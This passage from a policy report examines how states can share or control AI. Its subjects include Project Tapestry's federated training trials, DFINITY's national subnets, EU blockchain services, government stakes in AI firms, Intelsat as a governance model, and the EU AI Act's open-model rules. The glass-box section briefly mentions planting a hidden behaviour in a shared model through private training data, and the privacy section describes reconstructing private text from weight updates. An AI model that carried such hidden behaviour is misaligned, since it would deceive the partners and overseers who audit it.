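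Dean Wampler, who helps lead the design, proposed borrowing from open-source software, where maintainers review each contribution and keep a history of versions. Maintainers could then undo one partner's change if it proved harmful. This is probably harder with a model than with ordinary software. Once the core has merged a change, every partner's next round of training starts from weights that include it. Subtracting the change would not remove its influence on that later training, so a thorough correction might mean returning to an old version and repeating the later work.

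### What the first trials found

Tapestry completed its first stage, Milestone Zero, on 1 September. Four sites took part, at BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and in Sydney and Virginia. In two trials, they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site's training data stayed where it was.

In Tapestry's experiment, halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. DiLoCo lost far less quality from merging less often. The two experiments differed too much for a close comparison, but Tapestry's result suggests that infrequent merging may do more harm when the sites have different data and machines. Merging more often would help, but it would also increase traffic, which is hardest on partners with poor connections.

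The Indian site had more GPU and network capacity than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, having merged only a couple of updates from Australia. A country with a small node could therefore be a full member of the consortium and still have little effect on what its better-equipped partners learn.

Unlike Agora, Tapestry can't send more of the text to the faster site, because private data has to stay with its owner. It could make the faster site wait, but then expensive chips would stand idle.

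When a site in the trials lost contact with its peer, it kept training from the latest update it had. No site waited for another beyond a set limit. This is the trials' best evidence that a partner could leave and keep a working model, although it would stop receiving the others' improvements.

The most disappointing result for governments was that further training on text chosen to reflect a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A ministry that checked its national derivative only with a survey might conclude that the training had worked when users would notice no difference. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. The September finding makes it less clear how much that progress would matter to users, and the Alliance deserves credit for publishing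 it.

The next stage, Milestone One, was due to run from September to November. It was meant to bring in more sites, work out how often unequal sites should merge, and look for a way to change the model's behaviour as well as its survey answers. At the end of November, the AI Alliance's blog had no results from it.

For now, Tapestry also needs another developer's base model. According to its technical website, one group is responsible for choosing an existing open-weight model to start from, and the consortium plans to switch to its own models once it has enough computing power and data. It aims to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to try to match the leading companies no earlier than summer 2027, if the partners find the money, chips and data. Until then, a country that joined to avoid depending on foreign developers would still depend on whoever trained the starting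 model.

### Which partners are public bodies

India comes closest to participating as a state. BharatGen receives public funding and works with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public institute, with support from the government's India AI mission. The government's principal scientific adviser has endorsed Tapestry. The other members listed for the first stage are two public universities, Monash and Stony Brook University in New York, and two companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic.

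The AI Alliance says that Vietnam's National Innovation Center, a government body, is "engaged". People from Japan's economy ministry and the American government's Argonne National Laboratory attended the Paris workshop, in person or online, but attendance commits a government to very little. No ministry appears on the list of members. Public universities in a research consortium can give their country skills and some access, but their membership does not necessarily give its government a vote.

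### Does the data really stay private?

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Union's data protection authority, cautiously supports the basic idea. Its *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) explains that training a shared model in this way reduces privacy risks because the raw data stays with its holders. Some risk remains because the changes in the weights depend on the text that produced them. Someone who has the weights from before a change can test candidate sentences and keep those that would have caused a similar change.

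Antipov (2026), in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts could be read without access to the originals"), reports that an algorithm reconstructed private sentences in this general way, although the documents had never left their owners. The share recovered usually depends heavily on the model and on how much text goes into each update, so the same attack might recover much less from a large Tapestry site. Even so, a government could not safely tell its citizens that their records were private just because the files had stayed in the country.

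Tapestry's security group has listed this kind of leakage for analysis, along with two well-known defences. Secure aggregation combines encrypted updates so that the core can read only their total. Differential privacy adds random noise, which limits what an update can reveal about any one record but may make the model worse.

Secure aggregation seems hard to combine with Wampler's plan, because maintainers can't review or undo one partner's change if they see only the total. Frequent merging might also make leakage worse, since each update would reflect less text. Tax or hospital records are safest in a derivative model that never leaves the country. But then they wouldn't improve the shared base, and improving the base was the main reason to run a node instead of downloading a model.

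### Switzerland's 13 nodes

The Internet Computer, designed by the Swiss foundation DFINITY, is a network of data-centre machines that run applications on a blockchain. It divides the machines into "subnets", which, unlike Bittensor's, are groups of machines that all run the same programs and keep copies of the same data.

DFINITY announced the launch of a Swiss subnet at Davos in early 2026, according to MEXC's *Internet Computer Launches First National Subnet in Switzerland at Davos 2026* (2026). It has 13 nodes, ten in Switzerland and three in Liechtenstein. "National" refers to the location of the machines, and the tenant is a private company, Swiss Subnet AG. The subnet has operated as a closed trial for companies and government bodies.

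Independent businesses run the nodes. The only one known to be state-owned is Telecom Liechtenstein. The forum post *Happy Birthday Switzerland!* announced that it had signed up to operate a node and host a data centre. If it runs one node, Liechtenstein's government owns the company behind one machine in 13, and the Swiss government apparently owns none of the operators.

Swiss Subnet pays for the capacity in the network's token. The first six months cost about 41,000 tokens, which the software destroys instead of passing to the node operators. In return, the company decides who can use the subnet, although it owns none of the machines. It has this power because it controls the only program the network allows to install applications there. During the public discussion, a forum member pointed out that a single account controlled the program.

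A government that runs a node gains little power over the network. PR Newswire's *The Internet Computer Provides GDPR Ready Infrastructure* explains that the Network Nervous System, a voting system for people who lock up tokens, admits node operators and assigns them to subnets. The same system approves changes to the network's software. Swiss Subnet confirmed that its operators follow the same rules as all others, with "No exceptions." Most of the people who vote on those rules may live outside Switzerland.

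The Swiss state runs no nodes, but it has power over the subnet because ten of the 13 machines are on its territory. Under the voting rule described in the last section, 13 nodes can tolerate four failures, so the subnet would halt if five stopped working. A Swiss court could order any five of the ten operators to disconnect. Liechtenstein's courts could reach only three, too few to halt it. Token holders might vote to bring in replacements, but if those machines were abroad, the subnet would lose the feature its customers pay for.

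Keeping the machines in one country doesn't make every application running on them lawful. A developer of the rental system explained in the same discussion that each application has to meet data protection rules itself. An application could still collect too much information or send it abroad.

A government may also learn very little about what passes through a node it owns. In 2024, DFINITY announced plans to use a chip feature that seals off the software on its European subnet's machines from unauthorised access. This would stop a dishonest operator from reading users' data, but it would also stop a government agency that ran one of the machines. The agency would have to ask the application's owner for records, which it could do without a node.

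### Pakistan's agreement

The Pakistan Digital Authority, a government body, signed a memorandum of understanding with DFINITY on 10 February 2026 to set up a national subnet (DFINITY, 2026). The plan also includes a national messaging app, a DFINITY office in the country and training for officials and businesses. DFINITY promised 1,500 licences for Caffeine, its tool for building software from written instructions, though Axios' *Pakistan moves towards sovereign AI* gives the number as 1,000.

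DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, said Pakistan would be able to "build, own, and operate" its own AI and cloud services. Axios reports that DFINITY will provide hardware for the subnet. It is not clear whether Pakistan will own those machines, or who will replace them when they wear out. Even if Pakistan owns all of them, token holders will have to approve changes to the network's software by vote, unless Pakistan and DFINITY agree on a separate arrangement.

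There is little public evidence of progress since the signing. In *Pakistan Collaboration Status?*, a DFINITY forum thread, an investor complained of hearing almost nothing. Another member replied that a proposal for the data centres had just passed, and a third said the nodes were being set up and tested and would need at least three more months. None of them gave a source, so the messaging app and the subnet are best treated as plans. In August the United Nations Development Programme also agreed to work with DFINITY, but only to explore and test possible uses (UNDP, 2026).

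### Europe's shared blockchain

The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) has a longer record, although it has nothing to do with training AI. In April 2018, 21 EU countries and Norway agreed to build a common system for cross-border public services. The partnership later grew to include all 27 EU members, Norway and Liechtenstein. Governments chose who ran the nodes in their countries, often a public agency, a university or a research network. The European Commission coordinated the project and led work on the common software.

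The partners began with four uses: proving that documents are authentic, checking diplomas, giving people a digital identity they control, and sharing data between authorities. Work on diplomas made the most visible progress. A university signs a digital diploma and the graduate keeps it in an app. An employer in another country can then check the signature against a list of approved universities on the shared ledger. The diploma stays off the ledger, so the people who run the nodes cannot read it.

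Most of this activity consisted of trials and never became a service that many people used every day. Running nodes was easier than persuading thousands of universities, employers and offices to change their procedures. A blockchain also isn't essential, since the EU's new digital identity wallets can hold diplomas without EBSI.

In May 2024 the Commission established EUROPEUM, a consortium with its own legal identity, to take over and develop the system. Nine countries founded it, fewer than a third of the number in the old partnership. Members vote on its budget and plans. The old partnership gave governments a say through its committees, so in both arrangements a country's influence came from membership, not from running a node.

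### The same questions for each project

| Question | Project Tapestry | Swiss subnet | EBSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | Each partner | Independent operators, one of them state-owned | Organisations chosen by each country |
| Who admits nodes? | The consortium, under rules still in preparation | Token holders | The participating governments |
| Who updates the shared software or model? | The core, after reviewing partners' changes | Token holders | The Commission at first, then EUROPEUM |
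| Can a state leave with a working copy? | Yes, with the latest weights it received | Only if it rebuilds the service elsewhere | It can keep the records, but others may stop recognising new ones |
| Can it inspect the whole? | It can test the weights but not see other partners' data | It can study the public code but not other users' data | It can read the ledger but not people's diplomas |

A government loses least by leaving Tapestry, because a model works just as well after its owner leaves the consortium. A diploma register, such as the one on EBSI, is useful only as long as other countries accept its entries. India could therefore use the threat of leaving Tapestry as leverage, since it would keep what it had already gained. A country in EBSI has less leverage, because leaving would make its own graduates' diplomas harder to check.

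Good exit terms do not help a government understand the model it takes with it. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen argues that an AI system is sovereign when it is "a glass box", and that keeping it inside the country's borders is not enough. A Tapestry partner could test the shared model for weaknesses, but it could not read the private text another partner had used to train it. If someone had used that text to plant a hidden behaviour, ordinary tests might miss it. Hector Liu, of a university in Abu Dhabi, told the Paris workshop that developers should be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, in case a government later wants to audit the data or remove its influence. That would require Tapestry to let a trusted inspector examine the data at each site, and some governments that joined to keep their data private would probably refuse.

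## What does a government gain by owning a stake?

A government can take part in AI by owning part of a company that builds models, without running any machines itself. In early June 2026, President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company.

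A stake here means shares in a company. Shares usually bring in money, but the rights that come with them determine whether a government gets any say over how models are built or released.

| Right | What the holder can do | Could it affect how AI is built or released? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Receive dividends, or sell the shares at a gain | No |
| Ordinary votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers | Only indirectly, and only with a large holding |
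| Board seat | See internal plans and vote on major decisions | Yes, but other directors can outvote one member |
| Golden share | Veto certain decisions listed in advance | Yes, if the list includes releases |

A golden share is a special share, often a single one, that carries a veto. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The veto covers decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto.

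A golden share in an AI company could let a government veto the publication of a model's weights or the release of a model that had failed a safety test. It would not let the government order the company to build anything, though the prospect of a veto might change what engineers built.

A small stake can give a government more control than a large one. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained one of its three board seats. The US government owns a far larger share of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board.

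### Three American versions

| | Intel stake | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| Cost to the government | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| Votes | Cast with Intel's board, with limited exceptions | Not settled | Cast by a new commission |
| Board seats | None | None reported | As many as the votes can win |
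| Golden share | No | None reported | No |
| Status | Agreed in August 2025 | No deal known by early December 2026 | In committee when last recorded, in August 2026 |

**Intel.** The government turned grants it had promised Intel into 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. Intel described the holding as passive, with no "governance or information rights". Under the deal, the government also gave up the profit-sharing and repayment conditions it had attached to an earlier $2.2 billion in grants.

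One term does affect Intel's strategy. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms, falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. If the market price is above $20, that purchase would cost the other shareholders money. The term discourages a sale of the foundry without forbidding it, so it works like a weak golden share that covers only one decision.

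A large shareholder may also have influence that isn't written into any contract. Intel warned in a filing that the government's holding might limit future transactions that would benefit shareholders, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. Experts quoted by S&P Global saw a long-term risk in tying the company to the White House's priorities. This kind of influence is hard to measure, and the US government already had considerable influence over Intel before it owned any shares.

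In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would pool shares donated by AI companies and pass the benefits on to citizens. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. A person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

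OpenAI wanted other leading developers to give similar stakes. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. In June, Tech Times had described Anthropic as "sitting it out", and Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic does not seem to oppose the idea in principle, since it has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

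The administration had not decided what it wanted either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

### What 5% of OpenAI would buy

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, as The Next Web (2026) calculates. If the government could sell every share at that price, it would raise about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million Americans. If it kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6.

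The stake could also shrink. If OpenAI later issued 25% more shares, the 5% stake would fall to 4% unless the government bought more.

The government would have at most one vote in twenty. Even that overstates its power, because the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the company's directors under OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. The stake might help in court. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and Delaware law lets holders of 2% or more sue directors who fail to do so. A lawsuit would be slow, and judges usually defer to directors who can show that they weighed the two.

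To affect releases, the government would have to negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat, access to test results or a golden share. But it can already affect them in other ways. Tom's Hardware noted that the offer became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June, the Commerce Department shut off Fable without owning any of Anthropic. The 5% stake would mainly give the government a financial interest in releases that officials might need to stop.

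### Half of every large AI company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The Treasury would get half of each class, including any founders' shares with extra votes.

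The fund's stake would stay at 50% because the company would have to match later share issues too. If it sold 10 million new shares to pay for a data centre, it would give the fund another 10 million. Raising money this way would dilute existing owners twice as much as it does now, which is a serious drawback for an industry that needs so much capital.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, chips and other AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google, for example, would presumably have to split its AI work from its search engine, although the search engine relies on that work.

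A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, and it would probably win most contested votes because some shareholders never vote.

Sanders (2026) told the Senate that the government would have "equal representation" on company boards (Congressional Record, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). The bill may give the government more, because it requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. If a company gives every seat to the candidates with the most votes, the commission could fill the whole board with half the votes.

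These directors would be unusually free to put goals such as public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. They could therefore vote to delay a risky model even if the delay cost the company billions. None of the other American plans gives a government that kind of say over how AI is built.

Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the behaviour of competing companies. If the commission wanted every developer to hold back models with dangerous hacking skills, a rival or shareholder could argue that a common delay was prohibited coordination. Congress could fix this with an exception for safety.

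The bill, S. 4825, had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it on 18 June, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Why own shares instead of taxing profits?

Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on the public's books, code and conversations without paying for them, so the public should share the wealth. He bases his proposal on the oil funds of Alaska, which sends residents a yearly cheque, and Norway, whose fund is worth more than $2 trillion.

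That argument supports sharing the money, which a government can do without owning a stake. The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of profits, a larger claim than OpenAI's 5%. TechRepublic also describes agreements under which the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China. Shares have some advantages over a tax, because they can gain value years before a company makes a profit and the company cannot reduce the government's portion by moving profits abroad.

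Shares might also insure against job losses from AI. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies should earn more, and a public fund that owns shares in them would have more to pay out. Open-weight models weaken this argument. When a translator loses work to a model that anyone can download, competition may keep the price of running it close to cost, so most of the gain goes to customers and the fund gets very little.

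The oil funds are also a poor guide to the risk of Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. Norway invests its oil proceeds in thousands of companies abroad, which makes the country less dependent on one industry. Even with a broad mix of investments, Alaska's payments have varied from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

**Losses.** A government can lose money on shares it buys. The US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors in the 2008 financial crisis and lost about $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), though it had bought the shares to save the company. Senator Sanders's office points out in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that any fall in value would be the companies' loss, because the fund would pay nothing for its shares. The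 fund would have no purchase price to lose, but families who had come to rely on its payments would still lose income.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion a year means $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for it to receive that much, and many AI companies pay no dividends. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so any shortfall would have to be covered by borrowing or other taxes.

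The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% stake either rests on hype or is far too little to cover the damage AI might do. When a company donates the stake, what it expects in return matters more than what the shares are worth. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. If a government accepted free shares and then treated the donor leniently, that leniency could cost it more than $42.6 billion.

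The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that Sanders's bill would override company rules that require boards or shareholders to approve new shares. Opponents would probably also argue in court that the bill takes private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. Calling the measure a tax helps the government's case, but a tax that transfers half the ownership of selected companies would be very unusual. The Intel deal avoided this problem because the company agreed to it.

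**Competition.** An owner of half of every large AI company has less reason to want them to undercut one another. The ban on coordination addresses deliberate collusion, but directors who know that their main shareholder also owns half of their rivals might still compete less hard. The $200 million threshold could also discourage growth, since a firm that crossed it would lose half its shares at once. Analysts quoted by the news site The Center Square expected companies to move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating many companies that leave as still American, but it could not stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

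### Intelsat, a company owned by governments

Foreign governments would have no part in any of these plans. But many states can own something together, as they did with Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) is the system's founding treaty, signed in August 1964. Each country joined through its government or a telecommunications body. Each country's share of the estimated $200 million cost was also its share of the satellites and the votes. The founders based these shares on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

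The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, needed votes totalling at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. As the largest member, the United States had to find allies holding 12.5%, and Britain alone was not enough. On some of these questions, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it.

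The treaty also protected the American majority as Intelsat grew. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why others accepted these terms. European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. Membership gave them satellite service, a return on their money, free use of the inventions and some say in decisions. The treaty also provided for renegotiating the whole arrangement within a few years, when the Europeans expected to be in a stronger position.

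The United States could have gone ahead alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

The promised renegotiation reduced American power. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The text, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, gives two ways to pass an important decision. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could do so, however many votes they held. An American governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route without help, but needed three other governors to block the second.

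Intelsat reached every continent in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade. Then countries launched national and regional satellites, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic. Rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The governments kept one form of control by treaty, a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" meant to protect countries that depended on the service.

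### Would the same arrangement work for AI?

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. It argues that weighted votes could keep the United States in charge while giving allies real influence, and that a small group could start quickly under temporary rules. It does not claim that the project would be a good idea overall.

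Its study acknowledges several differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. AGI would matter more to armies than communications satellites did, so the United States might share less. Private companies already lead AI development, whereas governments developed much of the early satellite technology. The United States also depends more on its allies now. The Netherlands had 1% of Intelsat but could ask for much more in an AI project, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chipmaker needs.

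Buying in would also cost far more. Britain's 8.4% share of Intelsat came to $16.8 million, based on the original estimate, whereas 8.4% of OpenAI would cost about $72 billion at its March valuation. A new project could start smaller, but it would have to catch up with existing companies.

The harder problem is that Intelsat's members had no alternative at first, and their support faded once they did. A government today can download a Kimi model that was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December, so it has little reason to spend billions on a minority vote unless the shared project is well ahead of what it can download. Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, accepts that most of the benefit depends on the project having a monopoly on developing AGI. Owning shares would not secure that monopoly, because the project's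 members would still have to stop their own companies from competing and persuade China to do the same.

Intelsat's link between use and votes would also be difficult to copy, because nobody can count how often people in each country run a downloaded model. A company can count requests only to a model it hosts.

### What shares can reach

Shares give a government some influence over decisions a company has yet to make. A government-appointed director at Meta, for instance, could vote against publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Once the weights were out, the board could not recall them, and Meta would earn nothing directly from people who ran them on their own machines. Even a government that bought all of Moonshot could only withhold the next Kimi model, since it could not recall weights already published.

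Shares also don't protect a foreign owner from the company's home government. If Britain had owned 5% of Anthropic in June, it would still have lost access to Fable, because the American order bound the company regardless of who owned it. Britain could have used a board seat to argue for challenging the order in court, but the model would have stayed off in the meantime.

A token network would be much cheaper to buy into. All of Bittensor's tokens were worth about $3.4 billion in March, less than a tenth of the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI, although a large purchase would push up the price. A government with a big holding could direct rewards towards subnets whose owners accepted its conditions, and withdraw them from others. But it could not change the network's core software without the agreement of two of the three keyholders.

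## Can a state regulate a compliant part and leave the rest open?

A regulator that owns no shares or tokens can still reward developers, hosting companies and node owners who agree to take safety tests, keep records and check who their customers are. Anyone who declines can carry on without the reward.

Regulating only a compliant part creates two zones. In the compliant zone, the state knows who is responsible for each model or machine and can set conditions. Outside it, open development stays lawful, or at least the state does nothing to support it. The same model can be in both zones. For example, Amazon might run a Kimi model under the state's rules while a student runs the same file on a private server.

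### What a state can offer

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats liability, competition law, intellectual property, trade and government support as separate areas of policy on open AI. A state could offer rewards in several of these areas, though private companies control some of the most useful rewards.

| Reward | Who can grant it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Governments and publicly funded computing centres | Large companies have their own |
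| Government contracts | Ministries and public agencies | Many developers don't sell to the state |
| Legal protection | Legislatures, and regulators within their powers | Victims may lose a way to get compensation |
| Insurance | Insurers, perhaps with the state covering the largest losses | There are few past claims from which to set a price |
| Access to payments | Banks, card companies and token exchanges | A free model needs no payments |
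| Trusted listing | Safety institutes, standards bodies and download sites | Customers have to care about the list |

The European Union already gives companies and researchers computing power through its publicly supported AI Factories. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes a voluntary AI Pact that invites companies to meet the law's main duties early. The Commission could reserve some of the AI Factories' computing power for companies that join the pact.

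Governments can shape a market through their contracts if they buy enough. In *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, Donahoe and Komaitis (2026) recommend that public contracts require open interfaces and systems that a government can move to another supplier. They also want middle-sized countries to agree on common standards, because a global company can ignore one small customer more easily than a group of them. The same countries could require a safety test in every contract.

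A trusted listing is easy to grant, but customers need to know what the listing means. They would learn little from a pass in the White House's voluntary review, because officials had no plans in August to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

### When joining pays

Suppose compliance costs a developer *C* and brings benefits worth *B*. A developer who stays outside has a chance *p* of suffering a penalty *L*, and joining removes that chance. The developer gains by joining when

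*B* + *pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > (*C* − *B*)/*L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $10 million, *B* is $4 million and *L* is $50 million. Then *p* must be more than (10 − 4)/50, or 12%. For an anonymous participant, *p* is close to zero, so the benefit alone has to exceed the cost. The state would have to raise the benefit above $10 million or cut the cost of compliance below $4 million.

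If staying outside is lawful, the state cannot fine a developer for doing so. Any penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as damages a court awards after a model causes harm. Courts will probably rarely trace harm to a particular open model, so *p* may be small even for a well-known company. A state that leaves the outer zone free therefore has to make membership attractive in itself.

Compulsory rules raise *p*, but their effect depends on the size of the developer. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With the same invented cost and benefit, now counted in euros, a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million and gains by complying once *p* exceeds 2%. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks €15 million, so *p* has to exceed 40%. If the start-up has only €5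 million to lose, even a guaranteed penalty is too small to change its decision.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act combines compulsory duties with a partial exemption for open models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B would probably count. Stricter duties for models with "systemic risk" begin at 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

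| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical records for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
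| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption therefore saves an open developer some paperwork, on the theory that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Weights don't reveal what the developer trained them on, so the last two duties in the middle of the table, on copyright and training data, still apply. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, confirms that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that includes the most capable open models.

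To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the licence must also let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires users to get another licence once they have a certain number of customers. The developer cannot charge for the model but can sell optional support.

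The guidelines also allow a developer to forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety and to verify users' identities for security, provided the checks don't unfairly exclude people from particular countries. A model can therefore be legally open and still have some of the compliant zone's safeguards, at least until somebody passes on the model file.

A network like the one Pluralis Research designed would not qualify, because it keeps the weights from its participants and charges users for access, so it would have to complete the full paperwork. Under the guidelines, the provider of a jointly built model is usually whoever coordinates the group, and sometimes the group itself. For Covenant-72B, the provider is probably Covenant AI. If a network had no coordinator, an official would still have to find someone to contact.

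These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering developers to reduce risks, withdrawing models from the market and imposing fines. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, apply later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") (高, 2026) gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

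### A voluntary code inside a compulsory law

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a compliant zone is its code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it get lighter supervision, because the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code. Signing may also reduce their fines. Developers who don't sign have to show how else they comply, and they can expect more questions and requests to test their models.

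This reward matters only to a developer that expects the Commission to question it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies are well known and do a lot of business in Europe, so their *p* is probably much higher than that of a small group that uploads a model under a pseudonym.

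Another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, has uneven membership. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) ("The EU's 'conditional need'") reports about 190 signatories by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none of the main Chinese model developers. Huxiu suggests that signing to expand in Europe might expose Chinese developers to their own government's limits on exporting advanced weights. If so, a Chinese developer's *C* includes trouble with its own government, which Brussels can do little about.

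### The American safe harbour

On 23 October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposed a more explicit trade. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recommends protecting leading AI companies from antitrust liability when they work together on safety or on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. A company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

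Antitrust law forbids competitors from colluding, and some safety agreements can look like collusion. If several companies agree to delay a dangerous model, a court might see that as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025) lists restricting output among the main legal risks, along with dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information.

The public would get a steadier supply of American open models. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too occasional to plan around. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all run a published model, and competition between them pushes the price of using it towards the cost of the computing it needs.

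How much companies would give up for this protection is uncertain. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Congress could also grant the protection without asking for anything in return. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. If such a bill gave companies what they need without requiring them to publish any weights, they would have little reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's trade.

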